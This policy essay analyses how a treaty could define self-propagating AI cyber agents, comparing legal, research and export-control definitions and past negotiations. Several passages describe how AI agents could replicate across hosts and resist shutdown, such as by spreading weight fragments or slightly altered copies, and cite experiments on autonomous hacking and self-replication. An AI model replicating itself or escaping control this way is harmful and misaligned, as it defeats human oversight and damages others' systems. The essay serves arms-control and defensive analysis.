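# Defining self-propagation for AI cyber agents in treaty language

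## The four activities a ban would have to tell apart

In computing, self-propagation means that something on one machine causes itself, or a successor, to run on another. Computer worms have done this for decades. AI systems that can plan and carry out a break-in could do the same, and a treaty banning them would need wording that covers them but not activity that only resembles theirs.

These activities can closely resemble one another. An AI system can start other AI systems on remote machines as part of ordinary office work. An intruder can steer a long series of break-ins from a single server. Malware (software that acts on a machine against its owner's wishes) can send requests to an AI model on a company's computers and act on the replies. In each case, an investigator may later find several affected machines and little evidence of how one led to the next.

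### Worms, viruses and agents

A host is any device on which a program can run, from a server to a television box. A worm is malware that spreads from host to host without its operator breaking into each one separately. A virus inserts itself into another program or file and usually spreads when a person opens that file or passes it on. Usage varies, and some malware fits both definitions, but the difference matters to a drafter because a clause about spread "without human action" would cover most worms and miss many viruses.

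A ban that described only spread would have covered the research programs that were first called worms. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, adapted the word from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, and in 1982 they described their experiments in *The "Worm" Programs*. Their worm was a single computation spread over many machines on the laboratory's network, with one segment running on each. The segments stayed in contact, and when a machine dropped out, the remaining segments looked for an idle one and loaded a replacement there. One worm displayed pictures on idle screens, and another worked as an alarm clock. The researchers had permission to run them, but one small worm went wrong overnight, and the staff came in to find machines crashed across the building. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency command that they had built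 in beforehand.

A trained AI model consists of weights, a file of numbers that can be very large. The weights do nothing until other software runs them. To act over many steps, a model also needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model and a harness working together towards a goal. A sub-agent is an agent started by another agent, often with a different and narrower task. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while a hosted model stays on a provider's computers and users reach it over the internet.

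A hop is one step of spread from one host to the next, and a host's generation is the number of hops between it and the first host. A propagation tree is a diagram that shows which host caused each of the others to be compromised. A "replica" is a copy of the original agent, but the term has no settled meaning because people disagree about how similar the copy must be to the original.

### Three hosts in one office

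Suppose an office network has three hosts: a laptop (A), a file server (B) and a payroll machine (C). The table compares four activities that could take place on this network.

| Activity | What moves | What selects the next target | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying: a program copies itself from A to B, and from B to C | The program; for an AI agent, the harness and perhaps the weights | The copy on the newest host | On some or all of the hosts, or at a provider; an ordinary worm has no model |
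| Starting a sub-agent: an agent on A starts a different agent on B | A task, and sometimes a new harness | The agent on A | On A, on B or at a provider |
| Central direction: an operator's server breaks into A, B and C in turn | Commands, and often a remote-control program | The server, or the person using it | On the server or at a provider, if there is a model at all |
| Consulting a hosted model: a program on A requests instructions | Text, in both directions | The model's reply, the program's own rules or the operator | On the provider's computers |

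Self-copying is the activity most people associate with worms. The operator releases the program on A and doesn't need to do anything more. The program copies itself to B, and the copy on B finds C and copies itself there, which makes C a second-generation host. Switching off A then doesn't stop the spread.

With an AI agent, it is less obvious what "itself" refers to. The agent might copy both its harness and its weights to B, so that B could run without A. Or it might copy only the harness, which is small, and have every copy send its requests back to the weights on A. Losing A would then disable the whole operation, and a drafter would have to decide whether the harness on B counted as a replica.

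Starting a sub-agent can be routine. An office assistant on A, asked for last year's invoices, starts a search agent on B, which finds them and stops. The assistant has not copied itself, but the two agents may use the same model and nearly the same harness, and differ only in a paragraph of instructions. If the agent on B goes on to start a third agent on C, the propagation tree has the same shape as in self-copying. The two activities then differ in how alike the agents are and whether the owners of B and C agreed, neither of which the tree shows.

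Under central direction, one operator or server selects and launches each new compromise. The tree is a star with three separate hops from the server, and no host on the network causes the compromise of another. If defenders cut off the server, the spread stops.

In real intrusions, an outside server often cannot reach B directly, so the intruder enters A first and goes through it to B, which security specialists call lateral movement. B's records then show a connection from A, and C's may show one from B. A tree drawn from those connections would be a chain, as with a worm, even though the server made every choice. The server may also run an AI agent that picks targets with no person watching. That operation is highly autonomous, but the agent stays on the server.

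A program that consults a hosted model does not necessarily spread. It may send the model a description of what is on computer A, receive instructions and carry them out there. But if the instructions lead it to copy itself to computer B, and that copy opens its own connection to the provider, the operation becomes self-copying with the model elsewhere. It is arguably also central direction, because every target is selected on one company's computers, even if nobody at the company knows. A treaty that exempted centrally directed break-ins without saying whose direction counted might accidentally exempt this worm.

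### Why the wording has become a live question

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reported a laboratory worm driven by a language model. Estimates of what such worms could do outside a laboratory are rough. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research organisation GovAI asked experts how the risk would change if the relevant AI capability became widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, GovAI considers the figures highly uncertain, and the experts disagreed about which policies would help.

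The proposal closest to a treaty limit came on 22 September 2026, two days before US President Donald Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. In *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Howard Fei (2026) called on the two leaders to restrict states' use of AI-enabled adaptive worms against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. By "adaptive", Fei means that the worm revises its attack strategy as it spreads, whereas older worms follow logic fixed in advance.

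Fei argues largely that AI-driven worms would be hard to contain. Defenders can often disrupt a network of compromised machines by seizing its command servers, and a provider can suspend the account of anyone who misuses a hosted model. Neither step would reliably stop a worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it has taken over. Patching the flaw it first exploited might not either, since it could find another. Fei also expects such worms to let criminals and terrorists carry out large-scale attacks, because each compromise would need less human effort. In Fei's view, this gives the United States and China a shared interest. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 disrupted systems in both countries.

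Fei's limit is narrower than a ban. It covers only use, so states could still build and keep such worms, and it protects only certain targets, which do not include military networks. Such a limit fits worms poorly because a worm may spread beyond the network where its operator released it (Fei's example is NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017).

The term "AI-enabled" is also uncertain. Fei cites WeWorm, a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat. Researchers at the security firm Calif reported building it with AI help in about a week, work that would once have taken a larger team months. An AI that helps write a worm need not be running when the worm spreads, so a treaty would have to say whether such a worm counts as AI-enabled. Fei treats AI help in writing a worm separately from AI that runs as the worm spreads, which seems right.

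The US and Chinese governments were already discussing related subjects. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Nikkei report that Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the summit. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their regular trade consultations.

The summit produced less. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. It sets up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November 2026, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. None of the eight items limits worms or any other cyber operation.

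*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House fact sheet's passage on AI, which contains the same two commitments and no limit on worms. The passage uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". The two governments don't yet use the same name for the subject of their talks, and they are still some way from sharing a definition of one kind of cyber agent. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister added that the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" together, a phrase that would presumably cover worms and much else.

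The US and China also did not say what an incident is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had not published a threshold, a staffing plan or a separate date for the November exchange. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions.

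Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent went further the next day and described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a session of the AI Dialogue or software that spreads. As of early December, the dialogue appears to have produced no public text, and neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

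Bessent's formula would do little about worms because it requires only that a human be involved in the launch. An officer who releases a worm on host A meets that requirement, and nobody has to approve its spread to hosts B and C.

Proposals from US and Chinese security experts come closer to addressing the problem but still fall short. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals by two authors who had taken part in a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued that only humans should have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems,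 protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

The safeguards in that report concern targets and human control, and none refers to worms or self-spreading systems. Neither government had publicly endorsed them. But Jiang did identify a drafting problem that also applies to "self-propagating": the two countries could use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. To prevent this, Jiang urged a shared definition of "meaningful human control."

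### Three tests for a definition

One test of any wording is whether investigators could later tell, from the traces left behind, that an operation met the definition. Suppose they find the same program on hosts A, B and C. The program may have copied itself, or a server may have installed it three times. To tell which, investigators need records of what started the program on C and some evidence of who or what chose C. If the intruder has wiped B, that evidence may be gone. Wording that depends on something observable, such as a copy running on a second host, is easier to check than wording that depends on what the operator intended.

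A definition should also be hard to evade by redesign, where a developer builds a system that has the same effect but falls outside the treaty's wording. If a treaty prohibits programs that copy themselves, a developer can have the program on machine A write a somewhat different one for machine B. If it exempts centrally directed systems, the developer can add a server that automatically approves every hop. A line based on human approval has the same weakness unless the treaty defines approval, since one person could approve ten thousand targets with a single click.

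The opposite failing is a definition so broad that it covers lawful or harmless activity. The Xerox worms are the historical example. Current examples include software that installs updates across an office, data-centre systems that start more copies of a service when demand rises, and the assistant that sends a search agent to the file server. Adding "without authorisation" is an obvious fix, but drafters would then have to specify whose authorisation counts. If a government's permission were enough, a state could authorise its own worm. The host owner's permission would be a better standard, and it would also protect researchers who test worms on their own closed networks.

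A change in wording that helps on one test can hurt on another. Extending a ban from copies to "successors" covers programs that rewrite themselves at each hop, but it also covers many ordinary sub-agents. Requiring an exact copy excludes those sub-agents and gives investigators two files to compare, but a developer could evade the ban by altering a single character in each new copy.

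## Wording already used in laws, proposals and technical standards

Drafters can borrow from existing wording. Legislators, treaty negotiators, AI scientists and security researchers have all described something close to self-propagation, but for different purposes. Their definitions differ on what has to spread, what part a person plays, whose permission counts (if anyone's) and whether the program's purpose matters.

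### Criminal law

California's criminal law explicitly mentions self-propagation. The California Legislature's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) makes it an offence to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network. It defines a contaminant as a set of instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the intent or permission of the information's owner. The definition gives viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating" as examples, introduced by the phrase "include, but are not limited to".

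A program can therefore be a contaminant without spreading, and a prosecutor never has to show that it copied itself. For example, spyware that stays on one laptop and records what its owner types is a contaminant.

The offence is complete once a person has introduced the program. The program's later spread to other computers comes up only in a rule about jurisdiction, under which someone who causes access to a computer in another jurisdiction "by any means" counts as having accessed it personally. A person who releases a worm on host A therefore counts as having personally accessed host B if the worm spreads to B across a border. This rule makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it also removes the distinction between a worm and a series of manual break-ins, which a ban on self-propagation would need.

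California's rules on permission would work badly in a treaty. Under Section 502, the relevant permission is that of the owner of the information, who may not own the host. The section also exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, meaning acts "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". This sensibly protects a company's own technicians, but in a treaty the same words would excuse a military officer ordered to release a worm.

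The definition has lasted a long time. *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (DeGroot, 1991) treats the criminalisation of "computer contamination" as a recent change, and *AB 22* (California Legislature, 2009) contains the same core wording as the current code. The definition's breadth has probably helped it last, since it does not depend on how a particular generation of malware works.

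The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, "deliberately avoids" naming worms, viruses or trojans. The committee of member states that oversees the convention explained in its note on malware, published in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidances Notes* (2013), that such terms date quickly and would have made the treaty outdated too. The committee thought it impossible to describe even the known forms of malware in a statute, and preferred to look at "objectives and effects". Slides that the Council of Europe (2025) prepared for a meeting that November still list the malware note among the committee's guidance.

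The convention covers a worm for what it does to each machine: gaining illegal access, altering data or hindering the system. The committee also treats malware as a "device" designed or adapted mainly to commit those offences, so making or possessing it can be a crime before any break-in. Spread matters only at sentencing, where the committee suggested that governments might punish an attack more heavily if it affects "a significant number of systems". That heavier punishment could apply to an intruder who breaks into a thousand machines one at a time as well as to a worm that spreads to a thousand by itself.

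The same committee's guidance on botnets contains an argument against defining spread. A botnet is a network of compromised computers under someone else's control. The committee reasoned that the linking is irrelevant, because people also link computers for good purposes. It considered it relevant that the computers' owners have not consented and that the controller has a criminal purpose and causes major impact. The same reasoning could apply to self-copying, which the Xerox researchers used for an alarm clock. But it suits a criminal court better than an arms-control treaty, because a court judges a harm and the person responsible for it, while the case for a worm ban rests largely on the fear that nobody, including the operator, could stop the spread.

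The UN General Assembly adopted a second, potentially global convention in December 2024. Its text, published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), takes the same approach. States must criminalise accessing, intercepting or interfering with data or systems intentionally and "without right". They must also criminalise producing, selling or possessing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for those offences, if the person intends them to be used that way. Neither the definitions nor these offences mention copying or spread. The offence on programs excludes "authorized testing or protection" of a system, so it would not cover researchers who study worms on closed networks.

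Some of these provisions could fail to cover a worm that does little harm. States may limit the offence of data interference to cases of serious harm, and system interference requires "serious hindering". In a state that adopted the serious-harm limit, a worm that just copied itself and used a little spare computing power might count only as illegal access.

Both conventions cover access and interference but not self-propagation. They require states to punish certain acts by individuals, but they don't clearly restrain the states themselves, since a government could argue that its own officers had the right to carry out those acts. The definition of "intrusion software" added to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2013 was written for export control, but it too depends on how a program defeats a computer's defences, not on whether it spreads.

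### Proposals that turn on human approval

AI scientists have proposed a limit that centres on the human role. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes ruling out any AI system that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The statement came from a meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and Western countries. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

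The second phrase covers a developer who alters one character in each copy, because a slightly different program of equal ability still counts. At least on a literal reading, it does not cover a weaker successor, so an agent that sent a smaller, less capable agent to each new host could comply with the rule. The wording also does not mention a second host, so a copy in another folder on the same machine would count as much as one on a hospital's server.

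The phrase "approval and assistance" is strict because it requires both. An office assistant that starts a second instance of itself for an overnight job with its user's approval, but without the user's help, would break the rule. The rule is also lenient in a way that matters more for a treaty, because it accepts any human's approval. An intelligence officer who approves and helps with every copy onto foreign machines complies with it, even if the owners of those machines object.

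The signatories also wrote "able to", so their rule concerns what a system can do, not what it has done. They wanted developers to show, by testing or mathematical proof, that their systems would not violate the rule. Inspectors could apply such a rule before any outbreak, but they would need access to the system, which a state is unlikely to grant for a cyber weapon. Traces from hosts A, B and C would show that some system had the ability, but perhaps not which one.

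The Beijing text sets a separate red line against AI systems able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An AI worm could cross both lines. An AI agent that breaks into a thousand machines from one server, without copying itself, would cross only the cyberattack line.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit organisations, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which is supported by more than 300 prominent figures. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026 but does not define any. The organisers give examples but say they endorse none in particular, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

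One of the organisers' examples would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The organisers cite the scientists' consensus as its basis, but their version drops the requirement of assistance and the sentence about successors, so it is again unclear whether a modified copy counts. Another example concerns the "uncontrolled release" of cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which puts the focus on the person who releases the agent rather than on copying.

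The organisers' "termination principle" may be more useful for worms, although they did not write it with worms in mind. It would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them. This separates a centrally directed campaign, which ends when its server is shut down, from a worm that can outlive its first host, without having to define copying. An operator could still claim to have a working off switch, and outsiders could not easily test that claim.

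The World Economic Forum (2025) used a shorter phrase, "unauthorized self-replication", in its examples of AI red lines. The phrase does not distinguish between the right to enter someone's computer, which the conventions address, and human approval of the AI's actions, which the Beijing statement addresses. A state that authorised its own worm would meet the Beijing test even if the owners of the computers it entered had not given permission.

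In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University define MAICAs as "fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations". The definition does not require that an agent copy itself or that it act without the victim's consent. The word "military" limits the term by purpose, or at least by user, and would exclude a criminal group's use of the same software.

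A system can be called "fully autonomous" even if a human ordered the attack. In Dubber and Lazar's scenario, a state sponsor tells the system to disrupt another country's elections, and the system chooses the targets, methods and timing. Any treaty that refers to human control would have to specify which of these decisions it means.

They worry about "self-directed replication" and call it the decisive difference between losing control of a cyber agent and of a physical weapon, because a weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition while dispersed copies of an agent have no single point of failure. The system's designers might build replication in, or the system might start replicating on its own as a means to its goal. A definition that depends on the designer's intention would miss the second case.

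Dubber and Lazar also describe a design that is hard to fit under any definition based on copies. A system could divide its weights among many machines, with enough duplication that the remaining machines could replace any lost pieces. Each machine would hold only a fragment, so an investigator who examined one would not find a complete agent. They concede that slow connections would make this difficult, but they treat that as an engineering problem.

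They did not write their definition for a treaty, and they doubt that a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals an undisclosed flaw to prove it has one makes the flaw worthless. A ban would also do little to restrain rogue states or criminals, and might make defenders complacent. These objections concern verification and compliance more than wording, but they suggest that a usable definition should depend on evidence from the victims' machines rather than on disclosures by the attacker.

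### Definitions from research and industry

The most useful phrase for a drafter is in GovAI's report on AI-enabled worms, which defines a worm as malware that can autonomously spread from one system to another "without requiring the attacker to separately compromise each system". The word "separately" means the test applies each time the malware spreads to a new system, whereas Bessent's formula applies only to the launch.

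GovAI also accepts that some worms need help from a victim, such as someone who opens an infected attachment. Its wording requires inaction only from the attacker, so it covers email worms that a clause about spread "without human action" would miss.

"Attacker" would need its own definition. If an AI agent on a central server breaks into every host, a lawyer could argue that the human attacker did not compromise any of them separately, so the campaign is a worm. Another could reply that the malware did not propagate by itself, because the server broke into the hosts. A treaty could settle this by defining "attacker" to include any system the human attacker runs from outside the compromised hosts.

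Drafters should be careful not to copy the limit GovAI placed on the report's damage estimates, which leave out worms that change their code after release, such as Conficker. GovAI still calls these programs worms, so the limit is not part of its definition. In a treaty, the same limit would exclude many of the programs Fei had in mind.

Changes in code are a poor sign of AI involvement. Some older worms scrambled their own code to avoid detection, using a fixed routine that involved no judgement. A model-driven worm can choose a new attack at every hop without changing its own files. Another GovAI passage comes closer to identifying AI involvement by limiting the study to worms that "cannot agentically change their code". A drafter who wanted to ban only AI-driven worms might reverse that phrase and refer to worms that choose their methods as they spread, though "agentically" would need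 explaining.

One of the strictest definitions comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a "complete, functional replica" of itself on other machines or clusters "without human supervision". The replica consists of the model's weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. The definition does not depend on permission or purpose.

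An investigator could apply that list by checking whether each item is on host B. But the definition would exclude a worm that copied only its harness and sent prompts back to a model on host A, as well as any worm that relied on a hosted model.

The laboratory's own tests used a broader standard than its definition. Liu and colleagues put agents in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of machines under common management, and counted replication once an agent had launched at least one more instance of the service. Data-centre software routinely does this when demand rises. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, hosted models whose weights the agents could not copy. Parties to a treaty would be under more pressure than a careful research group to measure something broader than they had defined.

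*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Palisade Research, separates an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity, meaning whether it seeks to. It divides capability into hacking and copying, and copying into the transfer of prompts, weights and harness. In the experiments, a replica counts as a success once it answers requests. "Chain replication" is a stricter standard under which the replica must itself break into another host and set up a working copy there.

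A treaty could use that stricter standard. A single installation on B might be the result of self-copying or the work of an intruder, whereas a copy on B that goes on to compromise C shows the onward spread that makes worms hard to stop. However, investigators would need evidence from B about what caused the compromise of C. Propensity is less suitable for a treaty because it depends on what an AI system was trying to do, which would be harder to establish after an outbreak than what ran on which machines.

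MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attackers' methods, has separate entries for movement between machines and for the spread of text. Its entry on lateral movement covers techniques for entering and controlling remote systems on a network. It applies equally to intrusions carried out by a person at a keyboard, a central server or a worm. Another MITRE catalogue, on attacks against AI systems, includes prompts that cause a language model to repeat them in its output and so pass them on to other models. In that case only text moves between systems, not the models or their harnesses.

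The definition of replication once mattered for AI companies' safety policies too. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI similarly moved replication from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

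The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the same company policies as examples of red lines on AI behaviour already in operation. That may hold for other dangers, including cyberattacks, but both companies have moved away from a binding threshold on replication, which weakens the policies as a precedent for a treaty. The thresholds would have been an imperfect model anyway. They were used to assess ability before release and decide what precautions the developer should take, whereas a treaty on worms would also have to classify events that had already happened.

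### Which activities each wording covers

The table applies the main definitions to the four activities in the three-host office. It assumes that the hosts' owners have not consented to any of the activities. If they had validly consented, the offences in the three legal texts would generally not apply, but the tests based on human approval or a complete replica could still be met.

| Wording | Self-copying | Starting a sub-agent | Central direction | Consulting a hosted model |
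|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature: "computer contaminant" | Yes | Yes, if the new agent alters, records or sends information | Yes, for programs placed on the hosts | Yes, if the program alters, records or sends information |
| Budapest and UN conventions | Yes, as access or interference | Yes, as access or interference | Yes, as access or interference | Only for what the program does on the host |
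| IDAIS: copying without approval and assistance | Yes, for AI systems | Only if the new agent is at least similarly able | No, though the red line on cyberattacks may apply | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: replication example | Yes, for AI systems | Unclear | No | No |
| Dubber and Lazar: military AI cyber agents | Yes, if a military agent plans the operation | Yes, within such an operation | Yes, if an AI agent runs the server | Possibly, if the model plans the operation |
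| GovAI: worm | Yes | Only if the new agents keep spreading | No, if the server counts as the attacker | No |
| Liu and colleagues: complete replica | Only if weights, code and environment all move | No, unless the new agent is a complete replica | No | No |
| MITRE: lateral movement | Yes | Yes | Yes, for movement inside a network | No |

The legal texts cover nearly everything in the table because they do not distinguish between the activities. Only the wordings from GovAI, the Beijing scientists, the Global Call's organisers and the Shanghai laboratory distinguish self-copying from central direction, and of these only GovAI's covers a worm with no AI in it.

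### Copies or human decisions

A drafter can make that separation in two main ways. One is to define self-propagation by what arrives on the next host, as the Shanghai laboratory does. The other is to define it by the absence of a human decision, which is the main focus of the Beijing statement.

The best argument for looking at the copy is that copies leave evidence. An investigator can compare files from B and C without taking anyone's word about who approved what, and a commander's blanket approval doesn't change what is on the disks. The approach also fits the reason for concern, since working copies on other people's machines let a worm outlive its first host. It doesn't cover AI agents that break into networks from a government server, and major powers would be reluctant to give those up.

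The weakness of a definition based on copying is that it must specify how much of an agent counts as a copy. If the definition is strict, such as one that requires weights, code and environment together, developers could avoid it by designing agents that move only a harness or a fragment. A loose definition would cover sub-agents and ordinary office software. The computer scientist Fred Cohen faced a version of this problem in the 1980s and counted a "possibly evolved" copy as a copy, which helps with small alterations but doesn't specify how much a copy can change and still count.

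Those who would base the definition on human decisions can argue that people fear spread that no one chose and no one can recall, not copying itself, which companies do routinely. It makes little difference to a hospital whether the program on its server is an exact replica, a rewritten successor or one part of a divided model. A rule about decisions covers all three, and a developer can't escape it by changing the file. It also resembles language that governments already use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that in 2024 the US and Chinese heads of state agreed to keep humans, not AI, in control of decisions on nuclear weapons.

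Human approval is hard to prove because the operator holds the records and can withhold them or write them afterwards, and the traces on a victim's machine may look the same whether or not a person chose that machine. "Approval" can also mean anything from an order to attack a country to the selection of a single host.

GovAI's phrase takes something from each approach. It requires spread from system to system, which investigators can look for, and it depends on what the attacker had to do at each hop, which is a narrower test than whether a human was in control. It would still need to borrow criminal law's test of whether the host's owner gave permission, or else rely on the word "malicious" to protect legitimate research. But each added condition makes a breach harder to prove. If a breach requires spread without a separate decision and without permission, an accuser has to prove all three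 conditions, while an accused government can defend itself by casting doubt on any one of them.

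## What past negotiations show about disputed technical definitions

Governments have tried before to define technologies that have both harmful and legitimate uses, including spyware, autonomous weapons and toxic chemicals. In each case they argued at length over the wording, and the records show who objected, what changed and how long it took.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the US and Russia but not China, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods whose export they control. Each member writes the lists into its own law, and the arrangement itself is not a treaty. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European firms had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

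To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox that confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. It must also either extract or modify data, or change "the standard execution path" of another program so that that program carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude debuggers and other tools for examining software, copy-protection programs, and software that owners install to track a lost device.

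The definition does not depend on whether software spreads. Spyware that stays on one machine meets it if it hides from the antivirus program and copies out data, while a worm that spreads through poorly protected machines by guessing passwords might not, because it has nothing to evade.

The members controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but chose not to control intrusion software itself. The usual explanation is that such a control would have treated a traveller with an infected laptop as an exporter, along with any antivirus firm that sent a sample to a colleague abroad. The controls still covered the spyware firms' main product, which was the console that police forces used to create and manage infections.

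That arrangement suits centrally directed operations, in which the console stays on the operator's server. With a worm, the copy on B is both the intruding program and the system that delivers the next copy. A treaty that borrowed the Wassenaar wording would therefore cover worms, but also the consoles used in ordinary state espionage.

Security researchers objected that the definition described techniques they used every day. Sergey Bratus and three co-authors argued in 2014 that defensive products also alter how other programs run, for example to repair a flaw without restarting the machine. Researchers who find a flaw often write a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. The control on "technology" for developing intrusion software could then apply to the explanation they send to the maker of the flawed software.

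In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. US export law can treat sharing technical information with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so a company might have needed a licence for its own engineers to discuss a flaw. Google warned that it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The department received nearly 300 comments and shelved the draft, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

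In December 2017 the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. Both terms cover exchanges with the people responsible for fixing the problem. The members also narrowed the controls on surrounding systems by replacing "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control". A further exemption covers software updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the receiving system, provided the result is not itself intrusion software. The members did not change the core definition. The United States published its own version of the controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the members agreed on the definition.

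Some of the over-breadth came from the US draft, not the shared text, since the European Union applied the same list from the end of 2014 without comparable opposition. The controls also had some effect on their intended targets. In 2016 the Italian government revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the spyware firms that had prompted them. Still, much of the trouble came from a related clause rather than the definition itself. A worm treaty would run the same risk if it banned "developing" or "assisting" self-propagating agents, because those words would cover a laboratory that builds a worm to study it. The exemption for updates is worth copying because it refers to the owner of the receiving machine, whose permission neither California's law nor the Beijing scientists' red line mentions.

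### Autonomous weapons

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have met on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and a formal group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017.

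The members first disagreed about whether they needed a definition before discussing rules. Russia and Türkiye held that they did, while most other states were content with a "working characterization" (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Under a consensus rule, a state that insists on a definition first can hold up everything else by not agreeing to one.

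From 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE on LAWS, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. The November 2024 version described systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, required a system to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

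Replacing "and/or" with "and" excluded from the definition any system that lacked one of the three functions. India, Japan and Singapore favoured requiring all three, partly to keep guided missiles out, while New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those that thought "identify" would narrow the text too much. States also disagreed about "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep and most others feared would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) concludes that these apparently technical disputes reflect each state's interest in a broad or narrow instrument. Negotiators on worms should expect similar disputes. For example, a state with a large, centrally directed cyber force would have reason to favour a definition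 based on copying, whatever the definition's technical merits.

Under one clause in the December text, a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. This clause would transfer well to worms. By the same logic, an officer who told a worm to attack only payroll machines would not have chosen host C by doing so.

Agreement on the human role was harder to reach. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By the end of that week, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

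The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the report's characterization. The report now describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of all three functions, identifying, selecting and engaging, with fatal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

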